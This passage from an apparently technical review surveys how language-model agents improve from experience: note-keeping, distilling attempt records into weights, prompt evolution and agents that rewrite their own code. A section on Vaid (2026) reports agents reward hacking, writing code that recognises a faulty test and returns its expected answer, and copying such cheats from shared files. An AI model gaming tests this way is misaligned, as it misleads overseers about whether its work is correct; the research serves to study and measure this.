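An agent can also save a procedure as a program. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o explores a website, proposes a short task, attempts it, and judges from the record whether it succeeded. If so, it writes a Python function that performs the same actions, then tests and corrects the function. One function for a medical site takes a pill's markings, colour and shape and fills in the form that identifies the pill. Calling a function replaces a series of clicks, and a function can call other functions.

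After 160 rounds of practice and testing on each site, the agent's success rate on WebArena rose from 22.6% to 29.8%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, it rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. The practice needed no human demonstrations, but it took 800 rounds across WebArena's five sites.

The functions that GPT-4o had written also helped a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, raising its success rate on WebArena tasks from 9.2% to 14.1%. GPT-4o-mini improved without any practice of its own, so one agent's attempts can benefit many others. But it remained well below GPT-4o, which succeeded on 22.6% of tasks without the functions. Zheng and colleagues found that both models sometimes missed a suitable function or gave it the wrong input. One agent, asked to save a hamburger recipe, overlooked a function for searching recipes.

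### More notes can make an agent worse

Agents that keep updating their notes can lose what they gained. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a model distil lessons for agents from records of successful attempts or records with correct solutions. In WebShop, a simulated shop, an agent with lessons from eight examples succeeded 64% of the time. With lessons from 128 examples, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as with no notes.

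They also let a coding agent manage its own notes while it worked through visual puzzles, with full freedom to revise and delete them:

| Model | No notes | Best score | After 400 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Each model's best score is the highest of several measurements, so luck probably makes the decline look somewhat steeper than it was. The percentages are consistent with a test of 50 puzzles, on which GPT-5.5's fall from 78% to 68% would be only five puzzles. Still, all four models ended below their peaks, and only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without notes.

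The damage comes largely from rewriting. In a further experiment, GPT-5.4 updated its notes after every puzzle and ended with 43.2% accuracy. It reached 64.0% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 70.0% when it could only add notes and couldn't see the old ones while writing. With the raw records and no summaries, it reached 76.6%. Each rewrite can drop the condition under which a lesson holds, and the next rewrite then starts from the version without it.

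Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points, so confusion from a long context is unlikely to be the explanation. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarising only selectively, although the records eventually become too long for the context window.

#### Wrong lessons that return

An agent may relearn a wrong lesson after someone deletes the note that recorded it. Suppose a booking agent wrongly concludes that it must log in before choosing a table. It logs in on every later attempt, some of those attempts succeed, and their records all show a login before the booking. A model that summarises these records may infer the same wrong rule again.

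Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. Their remedy is to keep the records, write fresh advice for each task, and discard the advice afterwards. They compared this with other designs over ten rounds of practice, using three models on household tasks, shopping and simulated science experiments. These are the average success rates on held-out tasks:

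| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Lessons and records | 49.3% |
| Reflections (Reflexion) | 52.9% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with fresh advice for each task | 59.9% |

The best method also learns when to use successes, failures or plain records, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of discarding advice. A separate comparison isolates it by running the same system both ways on household tasks. With Llama 4 Scout, the system succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its advice and 26.7% when it saved the advice. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, the gap was much smaller, at 96.0% against 92.7%. The experiments show that saved advice can hurt performance, but the evidence that errors return through the records is only a correlation.

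Wrong records can also mislead an agent directly. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), adding errors to an agent's starting memory made its performance drop rapidly within 500 runs, because the agent imitated whatever it retrieved. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when agents grade their own attempts, the grades tend to be too high, and the error grows as later attempts copy overrated ones.

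#### Finding the right note, and using it on the right task

As the file grows, the agent has more irrelevant notes to sort through. The evidence on this is less direct, because most experiments change the content of the notes along with their number. In *LifeMem* (2026), GPT-4o-mini scored 44.1% when similar tasks came one after another and 39.6% when the same tasks came in random order. Holding back new records and adding them in groups of five recovered about 45% of the loss. These results suggest that mixed experience is harder to store and retrieve, but they don't show how the score changes as the file grows.

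Notes can also interfere with tasks that look similar. Zhang and colleagues found that lessons about picking up an object and placing it somewhere misled an agent that had to clean the object first. An agent that had practised only one narrow family of puzzles still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compares 15 ways of keeping notes and finds that none works consistently across all its settings. Stored procedures help most when they match the structure of the new task.

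So an agent that can learn one website or maze in a few attempts may need more attempts for a varied job. It may need new notes for each kind of task and a way to keep old notes from interfering.

### Improvement over a sequence of tasks

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on series of related professional assignments. More than 50 experts wrote 120 series of five assignments each. In one series, a chip engineer lists the bug fixes in a newer version of a processor design, then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the older design, and documents the remaining bugs for customers. The agent's weights stay fixed, but it can keep notes within a series and from one series to the next.

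An agent must satisfy every grading criterion, an average of about 27 per assignment, before it can move on. If it fails, it gets feedback on the general area of the problem and one chance to revise. The chance to revise raised the share of completed assignments by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and harness. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished 23.3% of the series.

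Assignments that an agent never reaches count as failures, so these figures look worse than the agent's performance on the work it attempted. If it had the same chance p of passing every assignment it reached, it would complete an average share of

(p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵) / 5

of each series. A value of p of about 0.76 gives 47.7%, and the agent would then finish p⁵, or about 26%, of the series, close to the actual 23.3%. The results therefore fit an agent that passes about three assignments in four and gets neither better nor worse along the way. Since later assignments are meant to be harder, the notes could be helping it keep up. The completion rate alone can't separate that help from what the model could do without notes.

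### Learning to cheat from one example

Agents can pick up bad habits from very few examples too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, for instance by writing code that recognised it and returned the expected answer.

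Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, 94% cheated if they saw a cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% if they saw only honest work. An automatic check gave this label to any code that passed the visible tests.

One example had most of the effect. These are the shares of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the file:

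| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's rate without an example was much higher than the 7% for agents working alone, probably because the agents in this experiment knew how the check worked. In another experiment, simply telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

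Vaid considers two explanations. The label may signal permission, or the example may show agents a method that works where every honest solution fails. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat less often when it was labeled "rejected" in the file, but after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

The same thing could happen to an agent that keeps notes on its own attempts. When the file presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when the file presented it as a teammate's. A system that saves whatever passes an automatic check would store such a cheat as a success and offer it as an example for the next task.

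Agents seem more likely to carry cheating over to a new problem when they continue the same conversation than when they pass on only written notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a new agent received only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

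## Training experience into the weights: software tasks and text games

An agent's notes help only while the agent can read them. Gou and colleagues looked for a way to train the same improvement into the weights without further attempts at the task. Their approach, Experience Distillation, is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a certain text as it would with that text in its context. Researchers first used context distillation for fixed texts such as instructions. Experience Distillation applies it to the record of the agent's own attempts at a task.

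### Collecting the record

The agent practised in two settings. The first was a set of six text-adventure games, such as Detective, where the player investigates a murder by typing commands like "go west". The agent played each game 6 to 12 times, for a total of 47 attempts and an average of 7.8 per game. Each attempt allowed up to 100 commands. The game restarted each time, but the earlier attempts stayed in the agent's context.

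The second setting used 749 software tasks. In each, the agent had to fix a reported problem in an existing program, and an automatic check accepted or rejected the fix. The code did not reset between attempts, so the agent continued from its own edits. Gou and colleagues ran each task 8 to 12 times, with up to 10 attempts per run, and kept one run per task in which the agent failed at least once before succeeding.

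One of these tasks involved a login library that splits large cookies (data a website stores in the browser to remember a user) into pieces. Users with large profiles could not log in properly. In its first attempt, the agent changed how the library writes the pieces, but the fix failed the check. In its second, it noticed that the library also read cookies wrongly, splitting them at every comma, including the comma in a date such as "Wed, 21 Oct". The agent fixed both the reading and the writing, and the result passed the check.

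The untrained model failed this task in all ten tries, but it succeeded ten times out of ten when the code was reset and its context included the record of both attempts.

### Training without new attempts

Experience Distillation uses two copies of the model. The teacher sees the record and the student doesn't. Ideally, the student would learn to act on a new attempt as the teacher would. The usual measure of the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probabilities and the student's:

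D( p₀(τ′ | record) ‖ p_θ(τ′) ) = E[ Σₜ D( π₀(· | hₜ, record) ‖ π_θ(· | hₜ) ) ]

Here τ′ is a new attempt, hₜ is its history up to step t, and π₀ and π_θ are the teacher's and student's policies. The probability of an attempt also depends on the environment's response probabilities, but these cancel in the ratio because the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. The ratio therefore depends only on the two policies' probabilities for the action at each step.

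The average, E, is difficult to compute because it is taken over attempts that the teacher would make. Collecting those attempts would take more interaction with the environment, which the method is meant to avoid.

Gou and colleagues therefore go back to the points the agent already reached in its recorded attempts. At each one, the teacher reads what the agent had seen so far, along with a condensed version of the whole record, and writes what it would do now. In the cookie task, for example, the teacher pointed out that the first attempt had failed because it fixed only the writing. The student then trains to produce the teacher's reasoning and action without the record. The loss is

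L(θ) = −Σₜ E[ log π_θ(a′ₜ | hₜ) ], with a′ₜ drawn from π₀(· | hₜ, record)

If the student gives the teacher's choice a probability of 1%, that choice adds 4.6 to the loss. At 50%, it adds 0.69.

The next training example starts from the next point in the record, which followed from what the agent actually did. Because the method never carries out the teacher's action, it needs neither new attempts nor a simulated environment. The drawback is that the student never trains on the results of the teacher's better choices, and it spends part of its training in situations that a better player would have avoided.

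Filling that gap with a simulation made the results worse. Gou and colleagues had a language model imitate the game, so that the teacher could take two actions with a simulated response in between. Over five games, the student kept 57.3% of the benefit of having the record in context, compared with 83.8% when the teacher took one action and stopped. In Detective, simulating whole attempts lowered the figure to 19.2%. In one of these simulations, the teacher typed "dance" in a closet and then tried singing, because the simulated game had awarded ten points for dancing even though its response was that dancing was impossible there.

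### How much of the improvement survives

The table shows the share of software tasks completed in a single try and the average percentage of available points earned in the games. Only the agent in the second row can read the record during the test.

| Method | Software tasks | Attempts per task | Text games | Attempts per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.3% | 0 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Record in context | 76.4% | 53 | 45.6 | 7.8 |
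| Plain training on the record | 8.0% | 53 | 17.8 | 7.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 53 | 43.8 | 7.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 505 | 29.9 | 448 |

The figure of 53 attempts per software task is the reported 505 for reinforcement learning divided by 9.6, the ratio between the two methods. It includes the runs that Gou and colleagues discarded.

To measure how much of the benefit moves into the weights, Gou and colleagues divide the gain after training by the gain from having the record in context. For the software tasks, this retained share is

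(51.4 − 5.3) / (76.4 − 5.3) = 64.8%

and for the games it is 93.4%. The measure is unreliable when the record itself adds little. In the game Reverb, the record raised the score only from 0 to 5. Two versions of the method scored 1.9 and 3.6 there, so a difference of 1.7 points changed the retained share from about 38% to 72%.

The training also increased the range of tasks the agent could solve, not just how consistently it solved them. With ten tries per task, the untrained model solved 31.9% of the software tasks at least once, and the trained model solved 80.9%. By contrast, Agent Q's training in the simulated shop hardly increased the number of requests the agent could solve within eight tries.

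### Why copying the record doesn't work

Plain training on the record, which teaches the model to reproduce what the agent did, retained 3.8% of the gain on software tasks and slightly lowered the average game score. The simplest reason is that most of what the agent did was wrong. In one task, a map application kept filtering its results after the user switched the filter off. The agent fixed this on its sixth attempt, so a model that imitates the whole record learns five rejected fixes along with the accepted one.

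Training only on the last attempt might not have helped much either. In the map task, the fifth attempt made the button send a reset signal, and the sixth changed the code that had been ignoring the signal. The sixth attempt started from the edited code, so repeating it on the original program would make only half the repair. In the final attempt, the model also relied on having read the earlier failures, which a model starting the task afresh doesn't have.

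Agent Q gained 48.6 points by imitating its own successes, each a complete booking that the agent had made from the start. In Experience Distillation, by contrast, the teacher reads the whole record and can put the complete repair into an early step. The teacher sometimes repeats a mistake, though. In the map task, it suggested two ideas that the accepted fix had left out.

### Training on the student's own attempts

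Gou and colleagues also tested a variant in which the student acts without seeing the record and the teacher, which can see it, judges every token the student writes. With the same amount of computing, this variant retained 9.1% of the gain in the game Balances and 0.4% in Detective, compared with 96.7% and 98.4% for the standard method. After training with the variant, the model filled its reasoning with "wait" and wavered between taking a piece of paper and reading it.

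Gou and colleagues suggest that the student rarely makes the good decisions on its own, so the teacher has little to reinforce. If a repair takes three unusual decisions and the student makes each one 5% of the time, it will make all three in only one attempt out of 8,000. In nearly all the others, the teacher is commenting on an attempt that has already gone wrong.

In *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on maths problems. They measured how often a model solved each problem in 128 tries, then trained it in both ways, each time with a teacher that had seen extra information about the solution. When the model solved a problem more than about 60% of the time before training, training on its own answers worked better. On problems it never solved, training on its own answers helped only marginally,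 while training on the teacher's answers still helped substantially.

They also had models learn invented facts with answers of 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. The models learned all four lengths quickly from the teacher's answers, but when they learned from their own answers, they learned the shortest first and the longest last. This fits the explanation, because the teacher can't usefully correct the end of an answer until the student gets the beginning right.

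Training on the teacher's attempts has a weakness of its own, called exposure bias. The student practises in situations that the teacher reached and may do badly in those it gets into by itself. Hao and colleagues address this by finding the part of the student's attempt that went wrong and having the teacher rewrite only that part. These are the success rates on two sets of agent tasks:

| Training | Online shopping | Household tasks |
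|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | 22.9% |
| On the student's own attempts | 23.4% | 24.4% |
| On attempts revised by the teacher | 43.4% | 18.4% |
| On the student's attempts, with only the faulty part rewritten | 52.4% | 33.1% |

Experience Distillation resembles the last row because the situations come from the agent's own record and the teacher supplies only the next action. That may be part of why it works well, but Gou and colleagues did not compare it with training on complete attempts that the teacher made in the real environment.

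### Is the comparison with reinforcement learning fair?

The reinforcement learning baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the software tasks and GRPO for the games. PPO is an older method that evaluates each attempt against a second network's prediction. Neither baseline let the agent read its earlier attempts.

Gou and colleagues take each baseline's best score but count all the attempts in its training run. For the games, this exaggerates the difference between GRPO and Experience Distillation. GRPO scored best after 240 attempts per game and then got worse, so a developer who stopped there would have used about 31 times as many attempts as Experience Distillation, rather than 57 times. PPO scored best at the end of its run, so its ratio of 9.6 isn't exaggerated in this way, but it was still improving and might have scored higher with more attempts.

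In another respect, the ratios favour reinforcement learning, because they compare the methods at different scores. A comparison at equal scores would count the attempts PPO needs to reach 51.4%, and PPO was still far below that after 505 attempts per task.

The choice of tasks also matters. Gou and colleagues kept only successful runs, so the agent could solve all 749 tasks within 120 attempts while reading its own record. The method would have no solution to pass on for tasks the agent can't solve this way. The PPO run used the same 749 tasks, but they were not chosen for being solvable without the record. The models were also internal to ByteDance, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly.

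Even so, it isn't surprising that reinforcement learning needed more attempts. Gou and colleagues show one reason with a small game in which the agent presses three coloured buttons. Only one of the 18 possible sequences wins, and the game reveals the result only at the end. An agent that never repeats a failed sequence needs at most 18 attempts. The untrained model nearly always chose the same two sequences. When one of these was the winner, GRPO raised the model's success rate from 60% to 100% in eight updates. But when the winning sequence was red, red, green, it never appeared in groups of 256 attempts, and the model learned nothing.

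The software data could probably also be collected with fewer attempts. Gou and colleagues kept at most 10 of about 53 attempts per task and discarded the rest, including some that might have contained useful lessons.

### New tasks

The main scores come from tasks the agent had practised, and for the software tasks the record contains an accepted fix. A program that reapplied the saved fix would pass nearly every software task without learning anything about programming. The rise from 5.3% to 51.4% therefore shows that the method can store solutions in the weights, but not that the agent has become a much better programmer.

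The trained model did not always copy the accepted fix. In one task, stored image addresses crashed a media library. The accepted fix solved this but also loosened an unrelated check on addresses that users type in. The teacher restored the check, and the trained model's fix also left that check unchanged. However, Gou and colleagues picked this case and seven others because the methods' results differed so sharply, so it is weak evidence of how often the trained model improves on the accepted fix.

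The 494 tasks excluded from practice are a better test of general skill. The success rate on them rose from 4.62% to 8.84%, which is probably a real gain but less than a tenth of the 46.1-point gain on practised tasks. With five tries per task, the share solved at least once rose from 20.4% to 26.1%.

| New tasks | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| In unfamiliar programs (278) | 4.72% | 8.87% |
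| In programs or libraries from practice (216) | 4.49% | 8.80% |

The gain was about the same whether or not the agent had practised on the program. This suggests that the agent carried over a general way of working, such as checking related parts of the code, rather than knowledge of particular programs. Gou and colleagues don't report how PPO did on these tasks, so PPO could be much less efficient on practised tasks and still transfer as well or better.

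The teacher may be part of the problem. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that a teacher with a lot of extra information expresses less doubt in its reasoning. A student that imitates it learns the practised problems quickly but also stops expressing doubt, which it needs to reconsider its reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Performance in maths fell by up to 40%. Gou and colleagues' model improved on new tasks, so any such harm was smaller than the benefit.

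Transfer also depends on how much the tasks have in common. In *Distilling Visual Agents from Limited Interaction Experience*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to navigate from images, using a teacher model nearly seven times as large. With four recorded attempts, the small model's success rate on new navigation tasks rose from 49.2% to 82.1%, close to the teacher's 85.0%. With one, it reached 73.8%.

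Zhou and colleagues chose the four attempts from a pool of 120, so the count should include all 120. Careful selection wasn't essential, since four attempts picked at random still gave 76.9% on average over repeated runs. It matters more that the larger model already knew how to navigate. It commented on 66 situations from the attempts, and each was used about 100 times in training. The experiment therefore shows how little interaction it takes to copy a better agent, and an agent that has to discover what works would need more.

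### Computing in place of attempts

In Experience Distillation, the student retained more of the gain when the teacher wrote more text from the same recorded attempts. With one pass over each attempt, the teacher wrote 0.17 times as much text as the 61.7-million-token record contained, and the student retained 31.8% of the gain. With 16 passes, the teacher wrote 2.79 times as much text as the record, or about 172 million tokens, and the student retained 64.8%.

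A retained share of 31.8% corresponds to a success rate of about 28%, so the version with the least teacher text still beat PPO's 17.7%. It used about 14,000 tokens of that text per task, compared with 230,000 for the full version.

Longer reasoning by the teacher also helped. In an experiment on Detective, asking the teacher to think more thoroughly raised the student's score from 50.7 to 71.8 with the same number of teacher responses.

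Gou and colleagues at first made each of the teacher's decisions a separate training example, so the model had to process the same long history again for every one. Packing all the decisions from an attempt into one sequence cut the total time by more than a factor of ten. The average game score stayed about the same, going from 43.1 to 43.8.

The method uses more computing than plain training on the record, but it may well use less than reinforcement learning. PPO makes 505 attempts per task, or about 378,000 in total. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens per attempt, it would write 378 million tokens. Collecting the record, also at 1,000 tokens per attempt, and generating all the teacher's text would take about 211 million. The 1,000 tokens are a guess, and the comparison leaves out the computing used for reading, which is high for the teacher because it reads a long record.

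### Self-distillation with fresh feedback

In Experience Distillation, the teacher and the student start as the same model, which makes it a kind of self-distillation. SDPO, the method of Hübotter and colleagues, is another. It trains on the student's own answers, much like the variant that failed in the text games, yet it worked well on programming problems. Its loss is

L(θ) = Σₜ D( π_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) )

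where x is the problem, y is the student's answer, y₍<t₎ is the part of it before token t, and f is the feedback. The second policy is the teacher, and training doesn't change it directly.

In an example from the paper, a user asks for a function that lists all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one that includes n, and the user replies that it should leave n out. With this reply in its context, the model gives a lower probability to the "+ 1" that made the list one number too long. If the probability fell from 90% to 5%, the training signal for that token would be ln(0.05 / 0.90), or −2.9, while tokens that the reply doesn't affect would get a signal near zero.

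Hübotter and colleagues also tried training on the teacher's successful answers, which is closer to what Gou and colleagues do. This reached 42.7% on the programming problems, compared with 48.8% for SDPO, even though the model had to write twice as many answers. It also damaged other abilities more, lowering the average score on four unrelated tests from 43.5 to 41.4, while SDPO lowered it to 42.4.

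The two teams got opposite rankings. The starting level probably explains part of this. Hübotter and colleagues' model solved 27.9% of the problems before training, so its own answers already contained a fair amount of correct behaviour. Zhou and colleagues' navigation model, which started at 49.2%, also learned more from its own responses (reaching 82.1%) than from the teacher's (74.2%). But 27.9% is well below the 60% at which Hao and colleagues found an advantage for the student's own answers, so the starting level can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is that SDPO gets new feedback on each new answer, whereas Gou and colleagues' teacher works from a fixed record.

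New feedback can help even when the teacher can't yet solve the problem. On the nine hardest programming problems, the teacher's first answers were almost never correct. Yet after 2,750 attempts per problem, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without learning. Keeping the feedback in the context instead of training on it did worst, at 35.6%. The context was full after about 1,000 attempts, and new feedback then replaced the oldest. Learning in context may therefore be the better choice for the first few attempts but work poorly by the thousandth.

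SDPO also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It beat GRPO by a wide margin with larger models and only slightly with small ones, and it did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Unlike the experiments above, *More Methods, Better Agents?* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take many steps. It compared GRPO with ten related self-distillation methods on household tasks, simulated science experiments, shopping and questions that require searching. The comparison took 132 training runs on models of three sizes. GRPO's average score was 49.7. Two methods scored higher, at 54.3 and 51.3, and the other eight scored lower. None beat GRPO consistently across tasks and model sizes. One method had the best shopping results at every size but reduced a model's success on household tasks from 34.1% to 1.5%.

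Zhong and colleagues did not test Experience Distillation or SDPO itself, and they ran each combination only once, so some of the differences are due to chance. Still, their results are a reason to be cautious about methods that only their inventors have tested.

### Repeating the cycle

An agent that has trained its experience into its weights can clear its context and collect more experience. Gou and colleagues repeated this cycle five times with six text games. In each cycle, the agent played every game four times, trained on the record and then discarded it. The average score rose from 7.1 to 47.0 after 20 attempts per game.

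The starting score is about half of 14.7, the average untrained score that Gou and colleagues report elsewhere for the same six games. One of the games differs from the main experiment, but that doesn't explain the gap. The starting model or the test conditions must have been different, so the 47.0 isn't directly comparable with the 43.8 from a single cycle. The experiment still shows that gains can accumulate in the weights, at least on games the agent keeps practising.

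Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, ran similar cycles and tested the agent on new maps. The games were Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target. Nobody told the agent the rules. It wrote down lessons from 15 to 50 attempts and then trained them into its weights with the method from *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026). Within each cycle, adding lessons to the context raised the success rate at first but then stopped helping. Training raised it further, and the next cycle started from there.

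Dong and colleagues' agent did better with lessons than with raw attempts, possibly because it added new lessons without editing old ones. The puzzle-solving agents that kept rewriting their notes did better with raw records.

The training used the student's own responses, the approach that failed for Gou and colleagues. It may have worked here because the rules of these games are short and apply to every map, while a route through Detective is long and useful only in that game. The training also used far more data, with 1,280 or 6,400 recorded attempts at one game in each cycle, compared with four per game in each of Gou and colleagues' cycles.

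## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

Only someone who controls a model's weights can train it on experience. The harness, which includes the agent's prompt, its tools and the program that runs it, is easier to change. An agent that writes code can rewrite any of these itself while the model stays the same.

Most systems of this kind repeat the same loop. A model reads the records of some attempts and proposes a change, the changed agent attempts a set of test tasks, and the system keeps or discards the change depending on the score. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), the simplest systems keep patching a single current version. This takes few attempts, but the search often gets stuck when an early choice limits later ones. Other systems keep an archive of versions and can branch from older ones. Recursive systems also let the agent rewrite the code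 that does the improving.

Every change needs its own batch of test attempts. With M versions and N tasks, that makes M × N attempts, so a search that tests 80 versions on 60 tasks each needs

80 × 60 = 4,800 attempts

At 14 steps each, the length of a restaurant booking, that would be about 67,000 steps. This kind of learning uses most of its interaction data for evaluation.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts

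*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) changes only the prompts. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, runs a system on a few practice tasks, then gives a language model the current prompt, the records of those runs, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model identifies the instructions that led to the failures and writes a new prompt. This is reflection, as in Reflexion, except that the lesson becomes part of the instructions for every later task. GEPA then runs the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the score goes up, it tests the prompt on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

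One system answered questions by searching for documents twice. The original prompt for the second search listed only the fields to read and produce. The evolved prompt told the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region's population.

GEPA randomly chooses which prompt to revise, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which each prompt is best. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves only task 1. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every task. It keeps B, despite its poor average, because B is the best prompt for task 4. It then revises A with a probability of three quarters and B with a probability of one quarter. Over four sets of tasks, this rule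 gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the prompt with the highest average.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind many of the web agents above. GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each set of tasks. These are the test scores with the model Qwen3 8B:

| Tasks | Untrained | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
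| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| Checking claims against documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without revealing private data (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
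| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA did better than GRPO on five of the six sets, with about a sixth as many attempts on average. GRPO did better on competition maths, perhaps because better instructions can't add much mathematical skill.

The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer" attempts than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. That prompt could be identified as the best only once the whole search had finished, after 3,593 attempts. GRPO also finished slightly below the untrained model on IFBench, so the 35x figure compares GEPA with a run that learned nothing useful.

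GEPA used most of its attempts only to score prompts on the validation set, though. It needed between 79 and 737 attempts at practice tasks to reach its best prompt, and on one set of tasks it matched GRPO's best validation score after six. So the reflection itself needs very little data, and a more efficient way of testing prompts could save most of the remaining attempts.

Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3 8B also worked with GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average score from 53.0 to 62.0 with no further search. Prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 mini itself raised the average to 65.2.

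### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits its own code

A Gödel machine, a theoretical idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test on programming tasks.

The first agent was a simple one that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another that could view or overwrite only whole files. In each round, a second model, OpenAI's o1, read the log of a failed task and suggested an improvement, which the agent then made in its own code. One of the most useful changes let the agent replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file. Later versions also made several attempts at a task and had a model pick the best.

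The system made 80 new versions in a run and kept every one that could still edit code. It chose which version to modify next with a probability proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + children)

where "children" is the number of working versions already made from it. A version that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27. The weaker version is therefore nearly three times as likely to be next. This gave better results than always modifying the best version, which reached only 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The full system went from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run took the agent from 14.2% to 30.7%.

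Zhang and colleagues tested the 80 versions in stages. Each version first tried 10 tasks. Those that could still edit code (51.3%, or 41 versions) tried 50 more, and a version among the top two with a score above 40% tried another 140. The first two stages therefore took at most about 2,850 attempts, compared with 4,800 if every version had tried all 60 tasks. Each version that reached the third stage added 140 attempts.

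A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 working versions would cost over $14,000. Evaluation therefore seems to account for most of the cost as well as most of the data.

Some of the improvement carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. But the agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini scored only 1.3 and 1.2 points higher than the original when it ran on the two Claude models. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself.

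### SelfSearch: improving without test scores

If evaluation uses most of the data, skipping it is an obvious way to use less. In SelfSearch, by Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), the agent gets an editable copy of its own code and the records of its two previous editing sessions, including the reasoning, the commands and the results. It looks for things that went badly, changes the copy and checks that it works. The copy then becomes the agent for the next session. The search uses no benchmark tasks or scores.

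Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations, and each reads the records of both. The "capability" line looks for abilities the agent lacks, and the "adaptive" line tries to improve how the agent changes its approach when something fails. In one session, the agent found that a long record had been cut short and wrote a text-search tool. A later version used that tool on a benchmark task to find the tests related to a function it had just repaired.

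Yang and colleagues tested the final agents on SWE-bench Verified, on a version of it with other programming languages, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. A stronger model from the same family did the editing:

| Success rate | Tasks | Original | Capability | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 120 | 75.0% | 77.5% | 75.0% |
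| SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6 Luna | 60 | 53.3% | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 43.8% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
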